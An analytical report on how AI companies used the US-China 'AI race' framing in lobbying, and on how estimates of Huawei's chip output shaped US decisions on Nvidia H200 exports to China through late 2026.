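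Other companies made the same argument in debates on antitrust, data privacy and public funding for AI, according to AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* (2023). The institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the argument cynical when used against antitrust law. It also pointed out that the Biden administration had accepted the goal of national strength but rejected the industry's conclusion. In an executive order on competition, the administration treated a more competitive technology industry as the way to serve the national interest.

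The framing gained official standing in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI published its final report. Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt led the commission, which Transformer describes as "stacked with industry insiders". Responsible Statecraft quotes the commission's warning that, without action, the United States would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade". The commission recommended more federal money for AI research, a much larger military AI budget, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines.

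AI suppliers stood to gain from most of this list. Schmidt founded White Stork, a start-up that develops attack drones for Ukraine, in August 2023. That was two years after the report, so it is weak evidence that he had a personal business in mind when he signed the report. The recommendation on chipmaking machines, however, would reduce sales in China for the American companies that make them.

### One race, two opposite policies

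In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer, citing reporting by WIRED, traces the restrictions to people who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. They included Jason Matheny, who had worked at Schmidt's commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became technology advisers in the White House.

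ChatGPT came out a month later, and a more dramatic argument then spread among officials. It held that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. If all three are true, delaying China by even a few months could decide the contest, and chips are the ingredient America is best placed to withhold. By January 2025, senior Biden officials were telling Axios that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting there first.

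Anthropic's Dario Amodei became a prominent advocate of this strategy, but he did not start it. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed that democracies build AI quickly while denying chips to their rivals. It appeared in 2024, two years after the controls, and Amodei credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a research organisation. In another 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to beat China. He soon launched a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He stood to profit if officials took his advice, although someone who sincerely believed his forecast would have made the same investments.

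The Trump administration continued to frame AI policy as a race with China but changed what counted as winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction that events had effectively disproved. If no sudden breakthrough is coming, there is much less reason to deny China chips, and winning becomes a matter of market share. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack includes everything from chips to finished models.

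That definition suited companies that sell abroad. Nvidia called export controls misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle as deeply unhappy with Biden's restrictions, which had closed off a large market. An October 2025 essay in Phenomenal World attributes the change of policy partly to profit, because American technology businesses had gained what they could from hardware controls and were looking for customers overseas.

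| | Biden administration | Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| What winning means | Reaching AGI before China | Getting most of the world to use American technology |
| Main method | Withholding advanced chips | Exporting chips, software and standards |
| Companies and organisations with similar views | Anthropic; RAND and CSET, both funded by Open Philanthropy; Eric Schmidt | Nvidia; Oracle; the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft |
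| Officials with outside ties | Jason Matheny (Schmidt's commission); Tarun Chhabra (later Anthropic); Ben Buchanan (CSET) | David Sacks (investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI); Sriram Krishnan (formerly Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm); Michael Kratsios (formerly Scale AI); Jacob Helberg (adviser to the head of Palantir) |

The officials in the Biden column came mostly from research institutes funded by a foundation, while those in the Trump column came from companies and investment firms. The foundation had industry links too. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. But these careers don't show who persuaded whom. A president who already wants to export chips will probably hire people who agree, and their former employers may have no further part in the decision.

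### What companies asked for in 2025

The day after attending Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. In it, he told the president that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale already worked for the Pentagon under a 2022 deal worth $249 million.

The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 of the comments it received on the AI Action Plan. In its fifteen-page submission, OpenAI (2025) asked for help in five areas and linked each to China.

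| OpenAI's request | Its claim about China | Its support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from state laws on the security of frontier models | State laws help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies | A count of 781 state bills, with no estimate of what they would cost |
| Exports to more countries, with no caps on computing power for trusted ones | China will press poorer countries to adopt models such as DeepSeek's | A comparison with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company |
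| A right to train models on copyrighted material | Chinese developers will have "unfettered access to data" | DeepSeek's rapid progress and Chinese state support for industry |
| Tax credits, loans and purchase guarantees for data centres | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects that the Chinese Communist Party backs | None |
| Faster government approval and buying of AI | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and armed forces | None |

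OpenAI called DeepSeek both "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" without giving a source for either claim. It had better evidence for its claim that DeepSeek's models would more readily explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud. It linked to a security evaluation by Cisco, an American network company, that anyone could repeat. OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model was no better than several American models, and that America's lead was narrow and shrinking.

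OpenAI used the race to justify its copyright request, arguing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use all the data they wanted and American companies could not rely on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. That may be a real disadvantage, but the argument applies equally to any other burden that American law imposes and Chinese law does not, and it does not address what authors would lose. Some of OpenAI's requests would also have helped it against American rivals. It suggested a fast track for selling AI to the government, and one possible criterion was that a supplier have its own model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking. OpenAI could expect to meet that condition, unlike many smaller suppliers.

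OpenAI offered better evidence in October 2025, when it wrote to the government about electricity. OpenAI (2025) reported that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51, figures that an official can look up. But the company also gave the American contribution as 12%, which could be misread as a share of global growth because the sentence before it was about China's share of that growth. The 51 gigawatts are 12% of China's 429. If they were 12% of the world total, the whole world would have added less capacity than China did.

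Anthropic worried about a different danger. Anthropic (2025) opened by supporting American "dominance and leadership" in AI and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*, then focused on R1 giving out information about biological weapons. A government laboratory can test that claim too. But Anthropic's main policy request was for tighter chip export controls, and withholding chips from a developer does not add the safeguards its model lacks. Linking the two requires arguing that Chinese developers will go on neglecting safeguards and that fewer chips will keep their models weaker. In written answers that the U.S. Congress (2025) published after a June 2025 House hearing, a witness cited DeepSeek's missing safeguards as a reason for stronger export controls.

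Google was less specific about the opponent. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) welcomed the administration's goal of American dominance. A summary on Google's blog spoke of a "global AI competition" and asked the government to fight restrictive foreign rules on AI, which affect Google because it sells in nearly every country. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that IBM wanted export controls to apply to hardware and not to model weights. In Fortune, Meyer's *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (2025) observed that the companies agreed that America should lead but disagreed about how.

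The first line of the finished Action Plan described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan called for reducing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and speeding up government purchasing, all of which OpenAI had requested. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the recommendations reflected the company's own submission, though Anthropic still wanted strict export controls and rules on transparency. These similarities don't prove that either company influenced the plan. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, before any company had commented, and the administration might have written much the same plan without them.

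### The race as an argument against regulation

Companies and their allies have also used the framing to oppose state regulation. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television ads that gave the same warning about a patchwork of state laws. Congress also considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in 2025 but did not pass it. Supporters had argued that America would lose to China without the ban.

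In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, examines whether this argument works on its own terms. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. He identifies three assumptions behind it: the lead from deregulating must last, regulation must slow companies substantially, and the extra speed must add more to national security than the missing safeguards take away.

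Abiri's case is strongest on the first assumption. He cites an index showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, and a lead that disappears so fast is not worth a permanent loss of safety rules. OpenAI used the same trend to argue for deregulation, saying that a country with a small lead must avoid delays. The shrinking gap alone cannot settle the dispute, which also depends on how much a few months' lead is worth. Someone who expects AGI to confer lasting dominance will give up far more for that lead than someone who expects AI to spread like earlier software.

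Abiri relies on less direct evidence about the second assumption. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and it is uncertain how far car makers' experience with such rules applies to AI developers. The third assumption is the hardest to test because it requires comparing attacks that rules might have prevented with advantages that speed might have brought, and nobody has good figures for either.

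European governments have adopted a version of this framing in which Europe must catch up with both the United States and China. AI Now describes a €20 billion European Commission initiative that includes "gigafactories" for training large models, and around €110 billion in investment pledges that President Macron announced in France in February 2025. Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI" for a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Governments have good reasons to want this, but they will need many chips to pursue it, and Nvidia is the leading supplier. Companies can also exploit the fear of falling behind by threatening to leave. In 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might quit the European Union if its regulations proved too burdensome, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. AI Now reports that OpenAI has also threatened to move its business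 out of the United States if the government did not support it enough.

### Did companies create the framing?

Three kinds of evidence suggest that they did: timing, personnel and wording. All three are weaker than they look.

Companies have often raised China when they wanted something. Zuckerberg did so when Congress was considering privacy rules, and Wang did so on the first full day of a new administration. This timing doesn't show that companies invented the argument, because they would time it to suit their interests either way. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that anyone can get a proposal through by attaching the word China to it. If she is right, companies were using a fear that officials already had. The government has also used the argument on companies. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary,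 cited China's ambitions when he appealed to technology companies to work with the military.

Industry and government could exchange ideas easily because they shared personnel. The Hill & Valley Forum, which Helberg co-founded, has brought technology leaders and legislators together since March 2023 to counter Chinese influence. People move in both directions; Chhabra, for example, went from the White House to Anthropic. Some companies also changed their rules to fit official priorities. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, Meta offered its Llama models for national security work that November, and Google relaxed its ban on weapons in February 2025.

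Senate hearings provide direct evidence of companies' influence on wording. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses linked the unhindered development of AI to American values, and several senators then repeated the link. One witness, Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, warned the senators against adopting China's approach to regulation. The order of speaking suggests that senators picked up the link from witnesses, but witnesses normally give their statements before senators question them, so a senator may seem to borrow an idea that he or she already held.

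In 2025 the companies adopted the government's wording. Trump's executive order of 23 January made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". OpenAI put that sentence at the top of its submission in March, Google quoted it in its opening paragraphs, and Anthropic wrote of maintaining and strengthening America's dominance. The companies were repeating the president's stated policy to his own staff, as one would expect if lobbying mostly helps officials who already agree. Similar wording can also be a coincidence. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Altman had reportedly used a similar phrase about China seven years before, but Americans have compared large crash programmes to the Manhattan Project for decades.

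Some critics hold that the race is unreal. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, that almost nobody outside the West promotes the strong version of this one, and that the companies racing towards AGI are mostly American and competing with each other. Other analysts accept much of the official view. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin agrees that the competition and its dangers are real, but disputes that it is a sprint to AGI that will give the winner a permanent advantage.

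On this evidence, companies did not create the fear of China, but they probably did more to shape what officials thought the race was about. The belief that China is a serious competitor has supported both withholding chips from China and selling them. To choose between those policies, an official needs a view on how close AGI is, how long a lead lasts and what a Chinese company could do with American hardware. Officials relied heavily on companies and people close to them for answers to these questions.

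### What China appears to want

The case for a sprint to AGI depends on China's intentions, and specialists on Chinese policy mostly describe priorities other than AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only to say that the country will explore ways to develop it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, sees continuity with the government's thinking six years earlier, when it already treated AI as a tool for economic, political and social goals.

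Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests a technology with many uses more than it does a machine that rivals human minds. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. An American official who reads the term as a declaration of intent to build superintelligence may therefore misunderstand a Chinese statement even when it is quoted accurately.

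Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee on China in written testimony that the country is running several AI races at once, including one on efficiency. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* similarly contrasts American investors, who are staking historic sums on the most advanced models, with China, which invests more narrowly in manufacturing and consumer products and expects strong competition between companies to spread the gains. China's approach may be partly a necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that a strategy of wide use suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data but fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, China's priorities could change once it had more chips, and advocates of export controls can cite the same evidence as a sign that the controls work.

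Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. Transformer plays this down by noting that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company to choose for this comparison. Chan's testimony cites a report that Alibaba planned to spend more than $50 billion on AI, which would make it a serious investor. The testimony also cites an estimate of about $650 billion for large American technology companies in 2026 alone.

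Chinese models are also closer to American ones than the difference in spending suggests. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's best model led its Chinese counterpart by 2.7% on one research institute's measure. Abiri cites a similar figure, 2%, from a year earlier, so the gap may have stopped closing, unless the two figures come from different tests. A small gap shows that Chinese developers are capable, but not whether their government has chosen AGI as a goal, since a company can come close to the frontier by building better products for ordinary customers.

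How a state uses its computing power would be more revealing. A state that wanted to reach AGI first would need to concentrate its scarce chips in a few large projects, and it could not easily hide the data centres. According to Transformer, the Chinese government has made no concerted attempt to concentrate chips in this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) reached a similar judgement, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and advises the United States to avoid provoking it into a race. The Action Plan is an example of how that might happen. When it appeared during a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that its opening line about a race for dominance had made life much harder for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

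## How did claims about Huawei's chips shape what Nvidia may sell to China?

The danger of selling an American chip to China depends partly on what the buyer could get instead. The sale adds little to China's computing power if the Chinese company Huawei can supply equally good chips in the same quantity, but it may add a great deal if Huawei cannot. American officials deciding what Nvidia could export therefore needed to know how good Huawei's chips were, and Nvidia was one of the companies that gave them assessments.

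The chips in dispute differ widely in computing power. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US limits on exports to China. The H200, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, does six to seven times as many calculations per second as the H20 in a number format common in AI training, according to Nvidia's specifications. Chips from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, are more powerful still.

### From the H20 to the H200

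In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, which in practice stopped the sales. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump defended the deal by calling the H20 an old chip and saying that Huawei had a similar one. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had given a different reason on television, saying he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

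Few H20s reached Chinese buyers after that. Beijing discouraged companies from buying them, and the Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark had offended senior Chinese officials. In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that large orders had never come in. So one offer to China had already failed when the administration turned to the H200.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump in early December 2025. When reporters asked whether China would accept the H200, he said Nvidia had no clue. On 8 December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip, with 25% going to the US government. Nvidia had also sought permission to sell Blackwell chips, but the administration never gave it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

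BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, published the detailed rule on 15 January 2026. It had previously refused licences by default for chips this powerful, but would now judge each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers, sales could not reduce the production capacity available to Americans, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. A Taiwanese company makes the H200, so the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government collected its 25% as a tariff when they entered.

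By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and roughly comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, but most of these chips had not reached their buyers. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, according to *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast.

### What officials concluded and what Nvidia argued

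Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cited one person familiar with the deliberations, who said that Trump saw a lower security risk in the H200 because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had reportedly judged that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed about as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a cabinet of linked Blackwell chips. They also reportedly expected Huawei to make a few million Ascend 910C chips, the type used in CloudMatrix, in 2026. The options they considered ranged from exporting no AI chips to overwhelming Huawei by flooding the Chinese market.

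This account of the president's decision relies on one unnamed person, which is weak evidence, and that person may have wanted the decision to look technical. In January Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the policy on different grounds, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* noted that the decision also followed trade negotiations with China, so it may have been partly a concession in a wider deal.

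Nvidia had been making the same comparison for months. In May 2025 Huang met privately with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to Reuters, he discussed Huawei's growing abilities and the danger that a popular Chinese model, tuned to run on Huawei chips, would create worldwide demand for them. Later that month he told Bloomberg that Huawei's technology was probably comparable to an H200, and that CloudMatrix scaled up to an even larger system than Nvidia's newest. Huang's praise for Huawei supported his request for permission to sell in China, so it was not a statement against interest, even though companies seldom praise competitors.

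Nvidia's claim and the officials' reported conclusion were very similar, and Huang saw the president days before the decision. Whether officials took the conclusion from Nvidia is unknown. They could have reached it without hearing from Huang, since Huawei had advertised CloudMatrix's specifications, independent analysts had published a detailed comparison in April 2025, and the government could consult its intelligence agencies and export specialists. Huang could also have drawn their attention to a comparison that they then checked.

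The refusal to allow Blackwell sales suggests that officials did not fully trust the comparison. The NVL72 contains Blackwell chips, so an official certain that Huawei already matched it would have had little security reason to withhold Blackwell from China while allowing sales of the weaker H200. The administration may have withheld Blackwell in case it was wrong about Huawei, or Trump may have chosen a compromise that pleased Nvidia without giving it everything it wanted. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times described the H200 approval as a sign of Huang's strong personal relationship with Trump.

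### One system and a year's output

SemiAnalysis, an American chip research firm, published the April 2025 comparison of the two systems. The table gives its main figures and ratios calculated from them. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, here in a number format that developers often use for training.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
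| Computing power of the system | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Computing power per chip | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
| Memory attached to the chips | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
| Power use | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |
| Power use per petaflop | 1.9 kilowatts | 0.8 kilowatts |

On these figures, Huawei's system outperforms Nvidia's, with two thirds more computing power and over three times the memory. Huawei achieves this by linking more than five times as many chips, each with less than a third of a Blackwell chip's computing power. The system uses almost four times as much electricity, but that is a smaller drawback in China than it would be in the United States because China adds so much generating capacity every year. The performance figures are also theoretical maximums, which don't account for how often a system breaks down or how well its software works. Developers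 who have written their programs for Nvidia chips also lose time in switching.

China can therefore build a system as powerful as Nvidia's, but the risk from exporting H200s depends on how many such systems it can build. Each one needs 384 chips, which greatly reduces the number of systems a factory can supply from its limited annual output.

Estimates of Huawei's output have varied widely. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In September Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Three months later, the reported assessment behind the H200 decision put the 2026 figure at a few million. The next table uses three million for "a few million" and assumes every chip is a 910C. An H200 delivers about 0.99 petaflops, so 1,000 910Cs have the computing power of about 790 H200s. For simplicity,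 the last column also treats AMD's approved chips as H200s.

| Huawei's yearly output | Complete CloudMatrix systems | Equivalent in H200s | The 879,868 approved chips, compared with that output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (Kessler, for 2025) | 520 | 158,000 | 5.6 times as much computing power |
| 600,000 (Bloomberg, for 2026) | 1,560 | 474,000 | 1.9 times as much |
| 3 million (December assessment, for 2026) | 7,800 | 2.4 million | 0.4 times as much |

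If Kessler's figure was right and Huawei's output stayed near it, the approved chips would give China more computing power than Huawei could make in five years. If Huawei instead made three million chips a year, the approved chips would add about 37% to one year's output, which is still substantial but much easier to describe as a low risk. Because CloudMatrix is equally good in every scenario, the case for exporting the H200 depended much more on the forecast of Huawei's output than on the comparison of systems, although the comparison got most of the attention.

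The estimates may differ partly because some people counted dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, while others counted chips. A 910C contains two dies, so counting dies doubles the figure. Huawei had also reportedly obtained a large stock of dies from Taiwan, and using them would temporarily raise its output without showing what Chinese factories could sustain. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the United States began restricting in December 2024. None of these explanations alone accounts for a rise from 200,000 to several million. Kessler, who gave Congress the lowest figure in June 2025, headed the agency that approved the H200 licences in 2026.

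### The case for selling and the case for withholding

Nvidia and the White House's David Sacks argued that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. They reasoned that developers who can buy Nvidia chips keep writing software for them, which leaves Huawei with fewer customers and less money for research, and gives other countries less reason to adopt Chinese systems. Nvidia's Jensen Huang warned that export controls had given competitors a market Nvidia once dominated. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

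Nvidia would gain revenue from every sale and weaken its strongest Chinese competitor. The administration would collect a quarter of the value of the sales and could point to a success in trade policy. These interests do not make the argument wrong, since an export ban does give Huawei a market without its main rival. Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market would grow from under 50% in 2025 to 86% in 2030.

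Anthropic gave the opposite advice. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Dario Amodei argued that training the most powerful models would soon take millions of chips. He accepted that Chinese engineers were as capable as American ones, so he thought access to chips would decide whether China kept up. If it got millions of them, it could stay level with the United States and devote more of its AI to military uses. Otherwise, he expected it to fall behind for at least a time. A year later, after BIS published the H200 rule, he compared selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

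Amodei's comparison reflects how strongly he felt more than it describes the chips, because H200s, unlike nuclear weapons, have many harmless uses. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, previously worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. In December 2025 he estimated that all of Huawei's AI chips together had about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year, and that the figure would fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 as Nvidia's chips improved faster. If his estimate was right, Huawei could not have replaced the H200s that China wanted to buy, however powerful a single CloudMatrix system was.

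Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, whose open-weight models cost customers much less than its own, and it would profit if they had fewer chips. Fewer Chinese buyers would also leave more chips for American buyers. But Anthropic also had some reason to keep quiet, because Nvidia, the supplier it was criticising, had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. McGuire had no chips or models to sell, but his reputation was tied to the policy that the administration was dismantling, which he had helped to run.

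Officials should learn most from asking both sides when the two have opposite interests, as Nvidia and Anthropic did. But the companies' advice helped less than it might have because neither could prove how many chips Huawei would make. Only Huawei and its suppliers, which were in China, knew that.

The two arguments for selling also conflict. If Huawei's chips are plentiful and as good as Nvidia's, Chinese buyers do not need the H200 and will not become dependent on it. But if they do need it, the sale gives them something Huawei cannot. An official can believe both arguments only if Huawei's chips fall within a narrow range, close enough to Nvidia's that the extra computing power is unimportant but far enough behind that customers still prefer Nvidia. Opponents of the sales had a different problem, because the more effectively controls keep chips from Chinese developers, the more those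 developers will pay Huawei to improve.

### What happened after the approval

Sacks, one of the policy's main supporters, expressed doubts within days of Trump's announcement. "They're rejecting our chips," he said on 12 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He thought China had understood the American strategy and preferred its own semiconductors. He based this on news reports.

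Deliveries took most of a year to begin. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reported that about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy the H200 by May 2026, but none had received any. In July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had started but were very few. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026), in the trade newspaper Digitimes, also reported that deliveries were negligible, although the group of licensed buyers was growing.

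According to two people cited in the Reuters report that CNA carried, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained around 10,000. Nvidia still reported $2.4 billion in sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure covers all its licensed Hopper products, and Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200.

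This record counts against the hope of making China dependent, because a government that wants to avoid dependence can stop the chips at the border. It counts equally against the belief that Huawei had made the H200 unimportant, because Chinese buyers wanted it badly. One person told Reuters that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year before. CNA reported that Chinese chips had yet to match some of the H200's abilities, which made it useful for training.

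Huawei's own statements also point to a shortage of chips. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that Huawei announced at its annual conference in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 super-nodes built from the 910C. A super-node is a group of closely linked machines, such as CloudMatrix. If each contained the full 384 chips, 1,000 super-nodes would hold 384,000 chips, with about half the computing power of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

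The deployment figure does not measure yearly output. It leaves out the chips Huawei sold in smaller servers and the newer Ascend 950, which had also gone into large-scale use. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of one 950 model in Inner Mongolia. Huawei may have made many more chips than the super-nodes contain, but nothing it announced comes close to confirming several million a year.

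*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand. Huawei also raised the price of one of its chips by 60%, blaming a lack of components. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the company had no plans to export AI chips on a large scale because it could not satisfy customers at home. Saying this does little to make Huawei look like a global rival to Nvidia, though a shortage also suggests that its chips are popular. Xu's statement weakens the warning that Huawei would quickly take over foreign markets if Nvidia left China. It is weaker evidence of how many chips Huawei makes, because demand could exceed supply at 600,000 chips a year or at three million.

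### The American reaction in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the 2018 export control law to publish the AI chip licence data, as the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The data showed who had asked for chips and how many BIS had allowed. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reported that BIS had approved 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba and ByteDance, and that orders by the transport company Didi, among others, were marked "not shipped".

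The data showed that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the car maker BYD were to receive 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. The Pentagon lists all four as companies with ties to the Chinese military. McGuire called this share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. BIS replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements and that it had always been open with Congress about approvals and refusals. Three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Still, BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips in sellers' requests.

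Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese-tied companies in about five months. Applicants may ask for more than they expect to get, but the size of the requests is also evidence that the two companies did not expect Huawei to fill the market with equivalent chips soon.

Nvidia had already stopped shipping by then. Kress, who was running the company temporarily, said on 17 November that it was no longer sending licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, so it is unclear whether Beijing's restrictions, American politics or something else was decisive. Nvidia still had other business in China. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500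 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is many times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper chips in the best quarter known.

Kress was in charge because Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports about his private life, including an alleged relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. The US government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China. According to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list in June 2025, and Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after Trump called in to the meeting. "I made the deal," Trump told CNBC. An official who wanted to challenge Nvidia's account of Huawei would have had to consider the company's closeness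 to Trump.

The affair also drew attention to a gap in the controls that let Chinese companies use Nvidia's best chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. The H200 licences were therefore a poor guide to how much American computing power China had. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries because of the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

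BIS (2026) issued this rule but, unusually for an agency's own regulation, described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to act on Megaspeed. Once the rule was in place, he said the proper chip restrictions existed and H200 sales needed no more.

The policy was still unsettled in December. Lutnick agreed to testify publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December about Nvidia's exports to China, according to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*. After Trump's November meeting with Xi Jinping, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that Trump had suggested China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years. By then Blackwell would be several generations old, and it would be easier to argue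 that Huawei already has something similar.

### How Beijing judged the same chips

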